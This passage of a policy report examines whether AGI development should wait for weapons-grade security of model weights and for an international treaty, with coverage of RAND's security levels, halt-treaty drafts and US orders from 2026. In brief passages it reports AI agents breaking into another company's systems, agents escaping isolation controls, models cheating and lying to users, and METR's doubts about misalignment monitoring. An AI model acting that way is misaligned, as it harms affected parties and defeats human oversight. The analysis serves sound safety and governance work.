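# Weapons-grade security and international regulation as conditions for building artificial general intelligence

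## What the proposals ask for, and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several leading AI companies have said they aim to build it. Some researchers, officials and campaigners argue that nobody should build it until developers protect their work as securely as governments protect sensitive weapons programmes, and an international regime governs that work. Others would require only one of these conditions, or neither.

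Much of the vocabulary comes from machine learning and nuclear arms control. People on different sides use the same words to mean different things, and "prerequisite" causes the most confusion.

### AGI and superintelligence

There is no generally agreed definition of AGI. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described it as human-level capability across a broad spectrum of cognitive skills. In *The future of AI* (2025), he described it as at least human level on all cognitive tasks. A system that beats people at mathematics, law and programming but cannot remember last week's conversation might meet the 2024 definition but would not meet the 2025 one.

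In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to make AGI measurable. Their standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a long-established theory from intelligence testing, they split human cognition into ten abilities and set tests for each. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old, but the uneven scores explain why people can look at one system and disagree about how near AGI is. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues, more basically, that human cognition is a poor yardstick for generality because it is not general in any meaningful sense.

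Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many proposals focus on preventing or controlling superintelligence, but would also restrict AGI as a step towards it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They want to stop development before anyone has an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years.

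A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a rule about "frontier models" covers a different set each year. Because inspectors can hardly enforce a ban on something they cannot recognise, people who draft treaties mostly avoid "AGI" and "frontier" as legal triggers and instead regulate a quantity that they can count.

### Compute, weights and insights

That quantity is training compute: the arithmetic that goes into training a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model learns by adjusting billions of numbers, its weights, until its outputs fit the training data. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the compute of the main training run as

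C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, N counts just those. A model that uses 100 billion weights and learns from 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴.

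Model weights are the numerical values a model learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief who has the weights also needs the model's architecture, its basic structure, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

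Model weights are often compared to weapons, but the comparison is awkward because weights are as easy to copy as a bomb design and nearly as ready to use as a finished bomb. A bomb design is useless without a factory and plutonium or enriched uranium, and a second bomb costs about as much as the first. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 manuscript *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made in Los Alamos. This slightly overstates what a thief would gain, since a stolen model still needs chips, and running thousands of copies needs a data centre. But the file is small enough to carry. According to a press report that Teun van der Weij quotes in his *Shortform*, an OpenAI representative with an armed escort brought a model's weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases.

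Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how developers use to build a model, whether recorded in code and documents or known only to staff. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes design ideas, training methods, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and ways to run it more cheaply. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak in a phone call. Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately. An insight can't be run on its own, but a thief with chips and engineers can apply it to every model they build afterwards.

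Insights also change what a given amount of compute can achieve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year. After three years at that pace, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had earlier taken more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty that fixes a compute limit but doesn't restrict research therefore gets weaker every year.

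Abilities can also spread without a break-in. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, so security measures can no longer protect them. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, and a customer with ordinary access can attempt it.

### The five security levels

When people in this debate ask for "SL4" or "SL5", they are using the scale RAND published in 2024 for protecting model weights. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND describes by the people, time and money devoted to a single operation.

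| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
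| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The security levels are unevenly spaced, with the attacker's budget growing a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, but is more cautious about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers. RAND wants two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5 the weights also move to a network with no connection to the outside world.

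The levels are cumulative, and a developer can be at different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights and gave the example of a company that reaches level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its insights. In this report, "SL3" with no asset named refers to weights.

### What the proposals borrow from nuclear weapons

Classification is the oldest of the borrowed controls. In the United States, officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the harm that its disclosure could do to national security. A reader needs both a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a need to know, so a cleared metallurgist has no right to read about codes. The most sensitive intelligence sits in separate compartments, each with its own access list. The law is stricter for nuclear weapons.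 In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress placed information about their design and manufacture under control by default, so that it counts as secret from the moment it exists. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and it is the closest precedent for treating a private company's algorithmic insights as state secrets. RAND's highest security level, SL5, calls for protection equivalent to that for compartmented Top Secret material. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) takes its comparison from wartime Los Alamos, which appeared on no map and where families arrived under code names.

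Nuclear operators also keep accounts of their material, much as a bank does of its cash. They measure the stock at the start of a period, add what arrives, subtract what leaves, and compare the result with a fresh measurement at the end:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − closing stock

Instruments are imperfect, so the gap between recorded and measured material is rarely exactly zero, and inspectors check whether it is larger than measurement error can explain. For plutonium, the amount they worry about is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. The method depends on plutonium being in only one place at a time. Model weights can be copied while the original stays in place, so a developer may start and end the year with one set and never learn that a perfect copy is running abroad.

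Treaty drafters count chips, which are physical, expensive and made by few firms. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. The number makes sense given their compute limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. They would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft treaty starts to require monitoring, and about four years to reach 10²⁴, where the prohibition starts.

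Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Inspectors check declared nuclear material against each state's accounts, and in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol of 1997 they can also look more widely for undeclared work. The agency cannot punish violations, but its board reports them to the United Nations Security Council. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Scher and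 colleagues propose a similar exchange for AI, in which states that join their agreement could get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Unlike the nuclear treaty, their agreement would not exempt the leading powers, so the United States and China would have to stop as well.

An earlier and more ambitious plan came from Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, in June 1946. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, from uranium mining onwards, and license the harmless ones. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only nuclear power, would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed before controls began. The commission approved the plan that December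 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Proposals for a single international AGI project descend from Baruch's plan and raise the same dispute over which side must act first.

### What "prerequisite" can mean

A prerequisite is a condition that someone must meet before AGI work may pass a stated point. People who agree on the condition often have different points in mind.

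Some proposals use "condition" to mean a requirement for continuing research. Scher and colleagues come close to this. They would limit training and also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes their proposed agreement harder to verify, because better algorithms would otherwise weaken the compute limits.

Other proposals mean a condition for training above a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁵, and separate proposals by Miotti and by Aguirre set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher than the lowest. Miotti and Aguirre would also require a licence or monitoring for runs above 10²⁵.

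OpenAI imposed a version of this condition on itself in 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and after early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have dangerous hacking ability. The company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It was also delaying its largest planned run of that kind until it had tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models behave as intended. Smaller training runs continued in the meantime.

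The mildest kind of proposal sets a condition for release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

Suppose that a developer protects its weights at SL3 and wants to start a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, larger than any it has done, and that the rule in force demands SL4. (SL3 is a realistic starting point: Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, guessed that most frontier developers were then between SL2 and SL3.)

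If SL4 is a condition for research, the developer must stop its research now. It cannot start the training run or do small experiments to learn how to do the run well. It can still sell its existing models and work on its security.

If SL4 is a condition for training above a threshold, the experiments continue, and the effect of the rule depends on where the threshold lies. Under the Miotti and Aguirre figures, a 10²⁶ run needs a licence or monitoring, and a regulator could make SL4 a term of the licence. The limits of Scher or Al Ramiah forbid the run outright, so reaching SL4 would not help.

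If SL4 is a condition for release, the developer can start training now and use the finished model internally, perhaps for AI research, before meeting the standard. This makes sense as a way to limit what customers might do with the model, but much less sense as a protection against theft. The weights exist from the first day of training, and an intelligence service could steal them during the months when they are protected only by defences designed to stop criminals.

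All of these versions leave open what happens once the developer reaches SL4. A condition is necessary if the work may not go ahead without it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough for the work to go ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg Law (2025) reported on 22 October 2025, shows the difference. Its signatories call for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Strictly, that wording makes both conditions necessary but does not guarantee that the ban ends when both are met, though many readers will assume it does.

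Neither security nor a treaty looks sufficient by itself. A developer at SL5 could still train a system that pursues goals nobody intended, and even if every member obeyed a treaty, it would not stop a thief from outside it. Having both would still not solve the problem of controlling the system. Similarly, RAND warns that strong defences against hacking do not make up for weak defences against bribery or burglary, because an attacker can use any of these methods to get in.

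A condition may also depend on what competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the AI company Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once AI can do the work of top research teams, but does not commit Anthropic to following that recommendation alone. The company argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

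The two conditions also affect each other. Anthropic would base the required level of security on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so a regime that bound more states could make SL4 enough where SL5 would otherwise be needed. But verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, could weaken security. Scher and colleagues concede that inspections risk leaking sensitive information.

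A proposal can also include both measures without making either a prerequisite for building AGI. In his 2025 speech *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, who worked on AI at the Pentagon, called for national-security protocols at AI companies and an AGI treaty with China. He also wanted the American military to adopt AI faster and American companies to sell it around the world.

### The main views and what divides them

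Those who put security first, Aschenbrenner among them, want developers to secure their model weights and research insights before AGI arrives, because a rival state could otherwise steal technology it had failed to build itself. A halt agreement is a treaty that forbids AI development beyond a set limit until agreed conditions are met. Its supporters think no developer can yet be trusted to continue, however good its security. Supporters of international licensing would let development continue under common control, as would supporters of a joint project, in which several states run a single AGI effort and forbid or restrict competing ones. Opponents of both conditions expect them to cause more harm, through delay, secrecy and concentrated power, than they would prevent.

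These camps have different values, but much of their disagreement is over three questions of fact: whether AI developers can be protected against states, whether an international agreement can be verified, and whether rival states would accept limits and keep to them.

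## The view that AI developers must first be secured like weapons programmes

People who put security first mostly want AGI built, and want their own country or its allies to build it. What they fear is that a rival state will steal it. Their argument runs on four premises:

1. AGI would give whoever holds it decisive military and economic power.
2. A thief can get it for a tiny part of what it cost to develop.
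3. The protection developers have today would not stop a capable state.
4. Protection that would stop one takes years to build.

If all four premises hold, work on protection has to start years before AGI exists, based on a forecast. But the premises are not equally strong, and the second depends on the third.

### Decisive power

Aschenbrenner gave the strongest version of the first premise in 2024. He thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, automate AI research and produce a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. A country a year or two behind would then face weapons it could not counter. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, reaches a similar conclusion without giving a timetable. He writes that if China gets advanced AGI first, it will gain "a strategic monopoly on global power".

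Nobody can test this directly, and the nearest precedent counts against it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but its monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe or blockading Berlin. Aschenbrenner would answer that AGI, unlike a bomb, could design better versions of itself. That may be right, but the argument requires AI research to speed itself up so fast that a rival close behind never catches up, which is a much stronger claim than that AGI would be very useful.

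The argument for strict security can be made without assuming that AGI will arrive. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo's 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, bases it on dependence on AI. Nevo, who worked on the RAND report that defined the five security levels, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI will raise world output by 7% over a decade, and claims by Google and Microsoft that AI already wrote as much as 30% of their code. Growth of 7% in ten years is about 0.7% a year, which would not give anyone a monopoly on power but is enough money to make theft and sabotage worthwhile. A foreign intelligence service, for example, would benefit from hiding a backdoor in a model that writes other people's software.

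### The price of a theft

Advocates usually assert the second premise without giving figures, but RAND's figures allow a rough estimate. Training Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. The most expensive operation that SL3 should withstand has a budget of $1 million, or about 0.5% of that cost. A $10 million operation of the SL4 class would cost about 5%. But the largest SL5 operation, at $1 billion, would cost about five times as much as the training run. A state that had to spend that much might have done better to train its own model, provided it could get the chips.

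The comparison is unfair in one respect to the premise that theft is cheap, because a training bill leaves out salaries and failed experiments, and the biggest runs now cost far more than they did in 2024. Even so, it shows that theft costs little because protection is weak. Moving a developer from SL3 to SL5 would raise the budget of the operations it can withstand from $1 million to $1 billion. That thousandfold increase is a better argument for spending on security than the low cost of theft alone.

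Stolen weights also lose value over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. If that continues, anyone with the latest methods could match a stolen model after two years using an eighth of the compute. This is one reason Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that protecting algorithmic insights was more urgent than protecting weights. He expected weights to become the main target later, once a model could do AI research by itself.

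The Soviet atomic bomb gives some idea of how much theft helps a state that already has good scientists. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the American plutonium design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb copied it. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, but the Soviet Union would have built a bomb anyway. The case is also a problem for anyone who treats wartime Los Alamos as the standard to copy, since its security did not stop Fuchs, an insider.

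### Weak defences and slow repairs

For the third premise, Arnold relies on an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which likened the leading developers' security to Swiss cheese. The report described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and another attack that let hackers work out a small model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption. Nevo adds that no existing facility or security plan would allow frontier AI to be fully used while also defending it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. Thiergart's guess that most developers were between SL2 and SL3 also supports the premise.

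This is good evidence that security is weak, but much poorer evidence that secrets have been stolen. Arnold thinks Chinese intelligence "probably" already has access to important secrets, including weights, but he infers this from China's abilities and its record in other industries. The FBI figure he cites, a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours, covers the whole economy.

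The fourth premise is the best supported. Nevo's plan for an SL5 data centre is a sequence of steps that is hard to shorten. Officials would first study whether such a site is feasible. They would then build small pilot sites, which would run models but not train them, to test the equipment and prepare the staff. Only then would they build at full scale, for tens of billions of dollars. Nevo would have government coordinate the effort over two to three years. AI tools may help repair software faster, but they can't pour concrete or vet a chip factory's suppliers, and Nevo expects attackers to adopt new tools faster than defenders, who have to test and approve them.

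Combined with short forecasts, however, this premise implies that AGI should be delayed, which neither Arnold nor Nevo asks for. Arnold writes that secure facilities take years while models advance towards human-level abilities on timelines "measured in months". If AGI is one year away and SL5 is three, a sprint that starts today still leaves two years in which a state could steal AGI, and the only sure way to close that gap is to delay AGI. Nevo instead proposes what he calls optionality, in which government and industry develop the tools now and deploy them if a model becomes strategically important. The pilot sites would also serve as emergency shelters for models whose importance developers discover only after training. Nevo stresses that having the tools does not in itself slow AI progress. That makes his plan much easier to accept, but it also means that SL5 is something to have ready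 rather than a strict prerequisite for AGI.

### What they want government to do

Aschenbrenner presented his plan partly as a prediction. He expected the American government to be running an AGI project of some kind by 2027 or 2028, because he found the idea that it would leave superintelligence to a start-up absurd. The leading developers and cloud companies would join the project more or less voluntarily, and democratic allies would take part. Its core researchers, perhaps a few hundred people, would move to a secure site, and Congress would supply huge sums of money. In the meantime, he wanted the companies to begin a crash programme on security with help from the intelligence agencies.

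Nevo keeps the companies separate and asks why they don't protect themselves better already. His answer is that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft or a backdoor. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. And a company that spends heavily on security while its competitors don't will fall behind them. So he wants the National Security Council and the White House science office to lead a national programme in five areas:

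| Area | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Software | The National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, help companies audit their code; the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, develops ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that it behaves as specified |
| Hardware | Agencies release anti-tamper technology that they have so far kept to themselves; the Commerce Department maps the supply chain, down to shipping routes |
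| Personnel | CISA and the defence vetting agency design background checks for staff with access to sensitive systems |
| Facilities | The defence or energy department builds pilot sites, then SL5 data centres that the government owns and runs with companies |
| Operations | The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' passwords |

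Arnold, a political scientist, favours more government compulsion than Nevo does, even though he has written books on the harms of government secrecy. He doubts, however, that a full Manhattan Project is necessary. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to disclose their safety tests but keep their weights and new algorithms secret, and the state would enforce that secrecy. For high-risk models he wants government-audited data centres, federal clearances for staff, and a new classification system that makes both the models and the methods for building them state secrets. A model's tier would depend on factors such as whether it can plan strategically, act on its own and resist attempts to change its goals. Of these plans, Arnold's comes closest to making security a real prerequisite, because a high-risk model could not lawfully exist outside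 the protected setting. It is also the hardest to administer, because a developer may learn that a model belongs in the top tier only after training it, when uncleared staff have already known the methods for months.

The argument was still being made at the end of 2026. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) starts from the principle that the security of frontier developers is a national security responsibility and not "a private business decision".

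An unsigned document, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows more directly from nuclear regulation. Within six months, federal agencies, including the energy department's national laboratories, would publish a scale of AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to models and buildings, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would check that safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. The third part, "weapons-grade accountability", applies to AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. Contractors would have to test these systems independently and disclose known risks, and would face penalties for hiding them.

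The nuclear model fits only partly. The energy department assigns a nuclear facility to a hazard category mainly by how much radioactive material it holds, which an inspector can weigh, and how far the harm from an accident could reach. An AI company has no equivalent material, so the levels would have to be based on tests of what each model can do, and those tests are much easier to dispute. The document also gives the examiners access but doesn't say they can stop a training run.

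Legislators and companies have taken up parts of this agenda. Arnold backed a bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, that would have the NSA write a security "playbook" for advanced AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let developers choose how to secure unpublished weights but require them to document their approach. Licensed auditors would check large developers twice a year, and violations of the safety requirements would cost up to $1 million a day. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. It draws on its experience with its own agents, which got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised some of its research infrastructure. Aschenbrenner and Arnold wrote mainly about keeping spies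 out, and security designed for that purpose may not contain a model.

### What has become American policy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It opens by stating that American policy is to protect AI from theft by adversaries, but its operative provisions deal mostly with the harm AI could do to other people's computers.

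The order told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

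An earlier draft of the order allowed a slower process of up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, and Trump withdrew a version in May, hours before the signing ceremony. Just Security, a law and policy site, attributes the withdrawal to worries that it could slow American companies in their race with China. It calls the classified test a sturdy foundation for reviewing models, but says that making participation voluntary undermines it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out similar gaps and warns that if agencies gather sensitive details of every leading model in federal systems, those systems become targets too.

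Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He had argued earlier, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards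 a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. A developer that has watched the government take a competitor's product off the market will not treat the next request as optional. Conner allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that no statute authorises the system and no outsider can check it, so a president could use it to reward friends.

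The legal basis looks weak. According to Just Security, the administration could not have imposed licensing without a statute, and courts would have blocked an attempt. The Harvard Law Review finds that export law fits AI models poorly, partly because in 2025 the administration itself rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. "De facto" is still a fair description, although it rests on two cases within one month, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree.

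More important for the security-first argument, officials intervene when a model is about to reach outsiders, but a spy can copy the weights months earlier. Neither the classified test nor the 30-day access requires a developer to protect the weights better.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the order, comes closer to what Nevo and Arnold asked for. It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The government may share intelligence on threats, stage mock attacks, help to vet staff, pay for joint research and strengthen the physical and cyber security of data centres. It may also give AI companies the kind of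 technical support that defence contractors receive. A separate clause called for a plan within 90 days, which should include commissioning high-security computing facilities for the government's own use.

The memorandum includes much of Nevo's list, but it sets no target such as SL5, provides no dedicated budget and places no duty on the companies. It orders baseline security practices only for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. A classified annex may contain more. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), eight leading AI companies agreed in May to deploy their technology on the military's classified networks. Copies of their models on those networks may well be more secure than the originals at the companies.

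### Does a secure lead buy safety or protect a race?

Supporters of a halt object that these security measures protect a race without stopping it. Better security keeps a rival from copying the leader's work but not from doing its own, and a state that can no longer steal may put more money into building. Secrecy also makes it harder for each side to tell how far ahead the other is or how careful it is being, so both may assume the worst. Preventing theft would not help if the leader then lost control of what it built.

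Aschenbrenner replied that a lead gives a developer time to work on safety. Suppose an American project is twelve months ahead of China, and theft would cut that to two. If the project keeps its secrets, it can stop for most of a year to test a dangerous system and still finish first. Otherwise it will almost immediately have to choose between safety and winning. He thought a treaty made before anyone had won was fanciful, because a state that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage. But he thought that once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits, and China would have no better choice.

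The arithmetic is sound, but it relies on a national lead, and individual companies decide whether to stop. Nevo himself describes American developers as competing intensely with one another. A company that is a year ahead of China but two weeks ahead of a competitor in the same city can't pause for a year, however good its security is. Aschenbrenner's government project would solve this by merging the companies, but it would also concentrate a great deal of power. The 2025 and 2026 proposals leave the companies competing, and none of them requires anyone to use the time that security saves; OpenAI's partial pause in 2026 lasted two weeks.

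The deal Aschenbrenner had in mind would still be a treaty, with limits that somebody has to verify, but his plan calls for gaining a lead before making the agreement. The United States tried that order once, with the Baruch plan, when it alone had the bomb. The Soviet Union was behind but had Fuchs's drawings and its own programme, and it rejected the offer and kept building.

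## The view that development must stop until a treaty is in force

Supporters of a halt agreement want the leading states to stop development before anyone has a superintelligence, and not to resume until people know how to build one safely. Aschenbrenner would instead have the United States win the race first and negotiate afterwards. Supporters of a halt think it matters little which country is ahead, because they expect any superintelligence built with present methods to escape its builder's control.

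### The case for stopping

Engineers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line, and nobody can read a system's goals from its weights or edit the weights to give it different ones. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a halt agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that developers who can't fix faults in systems that people can check are unlikely to fix them in a system smarter than the people checking it. They point out that users can still trick leading models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and that models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite training meant to prevent it.

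Most technologies became safer because engineers studied accidents and changed the design. They would get no second attempt with an AI able to take power from humanity permanently, so the argument for stopping needs only a modest probability of failure. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Nobody has the data to estimate such a probability, so the 10% mostly reflects how worried researchers are. But the argument would still hold if the figure were much lower. To justify continuing development, someone who accepts that extinction is possible needs to think that the chance is tiny or that waiting would do very great harm.

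One developer achieves little by holding back if the others continue. Anthropic gives this as a reason not to bind itself alone. Supporters of a halt accept the reasoning but conclude that all developers must stop together. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that bound no other country might gain a couple of years.

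Supporters of a halt argue that governments should not wait for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Once the weights of a dangerous model exist, inspectors have to control every computer that could run it, and by then there will be more chips in more places. Halt supporters also don't want to rely on early AGIs to do much of the research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), as some companies hope to. They argue that an early AGI may be too weak for this work, and that one strong enough may already be too dangerous to trust with it.

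### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the best recent test of the claim that nobody can show these systems to be safe, because in it a developer tries to do so. The report argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists ways the company could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

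On 20 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

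The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. The finding is still close to ideal for halt supporters because it attributes safety to limited ability, the one source of safety that developers are working hard to remove. But people who would rather pause later can also cite it, since it means there was no emergency in July.

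Much then depends on whether there will be a clear warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A threshold is a poor basis for a plan to stop in time if it is still unclear four months later whether models have crossed it.

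### Who would run the halt

MIRI's agreement, published in November 2025, has fifteen articles. Under Article I, members promise not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from developing it, and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is legally presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

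Article III would put the United States and China in charge. They would be the only initial members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would maintain the technical rules. Other states could join the agreement but would get a council seat only if both founders consented.

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a different council in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten filled by election. Most decisions need only a majority.

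A council of two is quicker and better reflects who holds power, but it has a serious drawback. Under Article X, a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site within 24 hours, requires consensus on the council. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory, whereas a council of fifteen could send inspectors in by majority vote. With only two members, each founder would have to rely on its own intelligence services instead.

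### What developers could still train

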